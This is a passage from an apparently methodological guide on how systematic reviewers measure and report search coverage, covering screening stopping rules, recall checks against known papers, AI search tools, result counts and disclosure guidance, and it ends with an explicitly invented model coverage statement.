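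Rechecking a sample of excluded records can also show how reliable the exclusions were. For *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a second reader checked 122 of 591 excluded records and restored seven. After adjusting for how it chose the sample, the team estimated that about 21 eligible papers remained among the records nobody had read twice. If so, screening had kept 98.6% of the eligible papers in the pool.

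Neither calculation covers papers that the search never returned. If a search finds 60% of the relevant papers and screening keeps 98.6% of those, the review includes 59%. Reporting only the screening figure would make the review look almost complete.

Many reviewers use software that learns from their decisions and moves the most promising records to the top. They then need a rule for when to stop. Kempny, Annac and colleagues (2026), in *When to stop reviewing*, simulated 35,000 screenings with one such program, ASReview, using records from five finished reviews. The share of records that someone would have to read before reaching the last relevant one varied enormously:

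| Review | Records | Relevant records | Average share to read | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bos | 4,878 | 10 | 2.9% | 0.1–4.4% |
| Hall | 8,793 | 104 | 13.0% | 1.8–22.4% |
| Van der Waal | 1,970 | 33 | 38.2% | 6.3–53.3% |
| Appenzeller-Herzog | 2,873 | 26 | 43.1% | 4.2–60.1% |
| Donners | 975 | 74 | 76.9% | 18.9–94.5% |

Stopping after a fixed percentage of records would therefore waste effort on some reviews and miss studies in others. Stopping after a long run of irrelevant records had the same problem. To avoid missing any studies, reviewers would have to wait for a run that averaged 2% of the records in the Bos review and 31% in the Appenzeller-Herzog review.

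Kempny and colleagues also tested a rule that estimates the number of relevant records from a random sample and stops when the reviewer has found that many. It worked in only 2% of the simulations. In 58% it missed at least one relevant record, and in the worst case it missed 84. In the other 40% the estimate was too high, so the reviewer would have kept reading after finding every relevant record. This is a strict test, because missing a single study counts as failure. The rules would do better for a reviewer content with 95% recall.

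Combining rules is safer than relying on one. The team behind *The AI risk repository*, a review of published lists of risks from AI, aimed to continue until four conditions were met:

- the software had surfaced all the key papers the team already knew
- the team had screened at least twice the estimated number of relevant records
- it had screened more than 10% of all the records
- the last 50 records contained nothing relevant

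The list of key papers protects against software that ranks one kind of document last, but only if the team already knows an example of that kind.

Two papers from June 2026 abandon recall as the target. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) proposes stopping when the evidence is sufficient for the decision, since reading further may not change the answer. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) also takes into account the decision-maker's costs and risks. Both approaches make sense if the unread studies resemble those already read. But if the software puts reports from poor districts last, the estimated effect of school meals could stabilize before the reviewer reads any of them.

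### Checking a search against known papers

Reviewers can list relevant papers in advance and see how many the search finds. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) used the reference lists of the two closest surveys and reports 95% recall, with an interval from 88% to 98%. It specifies that this is recall of the papers on those lists, not of all relevant work. Because the search centred on arXiv, the team also ran four web searches of a large archive of language-processing papers. They concluded that their coverage of work published only in that archive had a real but modest gap.

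The check is less informative if the reviewers also use the list to improve the search, because the search may then find the listed articles more reliably than other relevant ones. For *Existing evidence on the impact of changes in marine ecosystem structure and functioning on ecosystem service delivery*, the team chose 30 important articles and repeatedly adjusted its search terms to find more of them. The final search found 29, which the team reports as 96.7% comprehensiveness. Even if the team had kept the list separate, 29 out of 30 would be compatible with a true recall of about 83% to 99%.

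The papers reviewers already know also tend to be widely known. A more demanding test list would include a thesis, an agency report and a source in another language, and the reviewers would set the list aside until they had finished writing the queries.

### More indexes, references and languages

Searching several indexes also found more of the articles on the marine team's list. Web of Science alone found 25 of the 30, and adding Scopus and Google Scholar raised this to 29. Three of the five that Web of Science missed weren't indexed there. The team could have found the last article with broader terms, but some versions of that search returned too many records to manage and others lost different articles on the list.

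Ewald and colleagues (2022) likewise found that searching at least two databases improved recall. But the searches still missed 265 references that were in the databases. Of these, 30% had no abstract, compared with 11% of the references the searches found, and more of them dated from before 1991. Adding another index won't help much if its record for an old report is just as sparse.

Extra searches in the same indexes can find few new studies. *Modular literature review* reports 29 additional searches, run as a check, which produced 25 records. Fifteen were ineligible, two were already in the review, and four were in the reference lists of eligible articles. The review would probably have missed the other four without these searches. Most members of an expert panel also said that nothing was missing. This suggests that the review covered the well-known studies, but experts can overlook obscure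 ones too.

Following references can find relevant papers that a review would miss by stopping screening early. Kempny and colleagues describe a team that stopped after 100 irrelevant records in a row, having read 2,908 of 35,353. By checking the reference lists of the included studies, the team found more relevant papers among the records it had skipped. In the experiment by Sahu and colleagues, following references also greatly raised recall but produced very long candidate lists. It would have been a poor way to find the critical papers in Greenberg's network.

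The best evidence that searching in other languages finds more articles is the diabetes test, in which the extra articles came from a Latin American database. Running a translated query in an index that lacks the region's journals would probably find much less. Someone also has to read the results, or check a machine translation of them.

Searches of agency websites have had mixed results. The FDA's files greatly changed the evidence on older antidepressants, but a search of regulators' websites found no extra trials of reboxetine. The case for searching forums is weaker. Kirchner and colleagues showed that much AI alignment research appears on forums, but they didn't measure how many useful posts a forum search would add to a review, or how many poor ones reviewers would have to read.

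Better search terms can help with all of these searches. Hailey Wills, who designs searches for health reviews, reports in *Comprehensive Systematic and Scoping Review Searches and AI Tools* (2026) that Google's AI Overviews sometimes drew on videos of conference talks and supplied keywords that an ordinary first search would have missed. This is one person's experience, and Wills did not measure the gain. Wills still tests each term, and expects that checking an AI translation of a search from one database's format to another's would take about as long as translating it by hand.

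Signing in to a library produced the largest measured gain for AI tools, at least in the Spanish plume test. Al Kalbani and colleagues also recommend reading the tool's search record to see which sites blocked it, then searching those sites directly.

### Asking for the other side

In *AI Deep Research and Why the Old School Has Closed*, Weiss (2026) recommends following a deep research prompt with a second one that asks for arguments against the first answer. Weiss also suggests specifying languages, regions and types of source. This advice is sensible and easy to follow, particularly for someone new to a subject, but Weiss gives no figures for how many extra sources it helps find.

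Greenberg's citation network would make a good test. Researchers could ask a tool for the evidence that beta amyloid damages muscle in inclusion body myositis, both with and without a request for opposing evidence. They could run each version several times and count how many of the six critical papers appear. They would need to block Greenberg's own article, which identifies those papers. They should also count weak or irrelevant objections, because a tool told to find disagreement may produce them.

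Weiss also suggests giving the same prompt to several tools, but warns that one tool can't validate another if both use the same data. Shared preferences also limit this approach. Mixing eleven models removed only about a quarter of the excess overlap in the experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues.

### What a result count means

Tay (2026), in *The Return of the Hit Count in academic AI search?*, explains that searchers use the exact hit count of a traditional database to adjust their queries. A count of 123,452 suggests that a query is too broad, and a count of five suggests that it is too narrow.

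Semantic search has no such count, because it can rank every document in the index and the tool has to cut the list off somewhere. Scopus's semantic search, for example, shows the top 100 results whether the subject has 30 relevant papers or 3,000.

Some tools now also display a larger number. In one of Tay's searches, JSTOR's Dynamic Search showed 52 results selected from 10,526. Tay thinks the larger number is most likely how many candidates the system considered before ranking them. Those candidates aren't necessarily all relevant, and some of the 10,474 that weren't selected may be. A searcher who narrowed a query because the number looked too high could lose useful papers for no reason.

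Even an exact count depends on what text the database can search. A search for the phrase "Spanish plume" returned 11 results in Web of Science and 183 in Google Scholar, which searches full text.

### What guidance asks reviewers to disclose

In October 2025, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence published a joint *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025). It allows authors to use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour of their review, and holds them responsible for the result. If AI makes or suggests judgements, authors should report:

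- the tool's name and version, and the dates of use
- what they used it for and which parts of the review it affected
- why it is suitable, including evidence from tests of its performance
- any financial or other interest they have in the tool, and who funds it
- its limitations and possible biases, with the likely effect of each

The statement also asks authors to share prompts, outputs and code where practical. Its examples of judgements include deciding whether a study is eligible and extracting its data, but not deciding which papers a search returns. Since a tool that ranks thousands of papers and shows 50 is doing something very similar to judging eligibility, it would help if authors reported that step too.

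The statement supports RAISE, a set of recommendations on the responsible use of AI in reviews. RAISE first appeared in September 2024 and has changed several times since. Cochrane published extracts from the 2026 edition, which accepts search agents such as Undermind and Elicit for early exploration of the literature but says they "should not be used as part of any formal evidence retrieval". That is stricter than allowing them as a supplement, which Lau and Golder's results support. Authors who do use an agent this way should report separately what it added.

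PRISMA-S, the 2021 PRISMA checklist for reporting searches, has 16 items covering matters such as the databases used, the full search strategies, the dates, citation searching and the removal of duplicates. Most of this applies equally well to an AI search, but the checklist predates deep research tools. Reporting the prompt may not let anyone repeat the search, because the same prompt can return different papers the next day. Authors should also save the queries the tool generated and the list of records it returned.

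Current practice falls well short of this. Scotti, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis*, examined 2,271 reviews from Cochrane, Campbell and the journal *Environmental Evidence*. About 12% used software with machine-learning features, and in about 90% of those, it was unclear whether the authors had used the features. These publishers have relatively high standards, so reporting elsewhere may well be worse.

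### A model coverage statement

A short statement near the start of a review can give readers what they need to judge its coverage. The details below are invented.

> We reviewed the evidence on whether free school meals raise attendance. Between 2 and 6 November 2026 we ran an AI search agent and keyword searches in OpenAlex and Scopus, in English and Portuguese, with a university library login. We also searched the websites of two education ministries. The appendix gives the agent's version, prompts, queries and full list of results. We found 4,200 different records and kept 60. We re-read a random 300 of the 4,140 we had rejected and found none relevant, so up to about 40 relevant papers could remain among the rejected records. This figure doesn't include papers that our searches never returned. The searches found 20 of the 25 relevant papers we had listed before writing the queries, and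 three of the five they missed were agency reports. We could not open 31 records, mostly scanned reports from before 1995, and we did not search in other languages or on forums. Our estimate may be too low for poor rural districts, because local agencies carried out most of the evaluations there.
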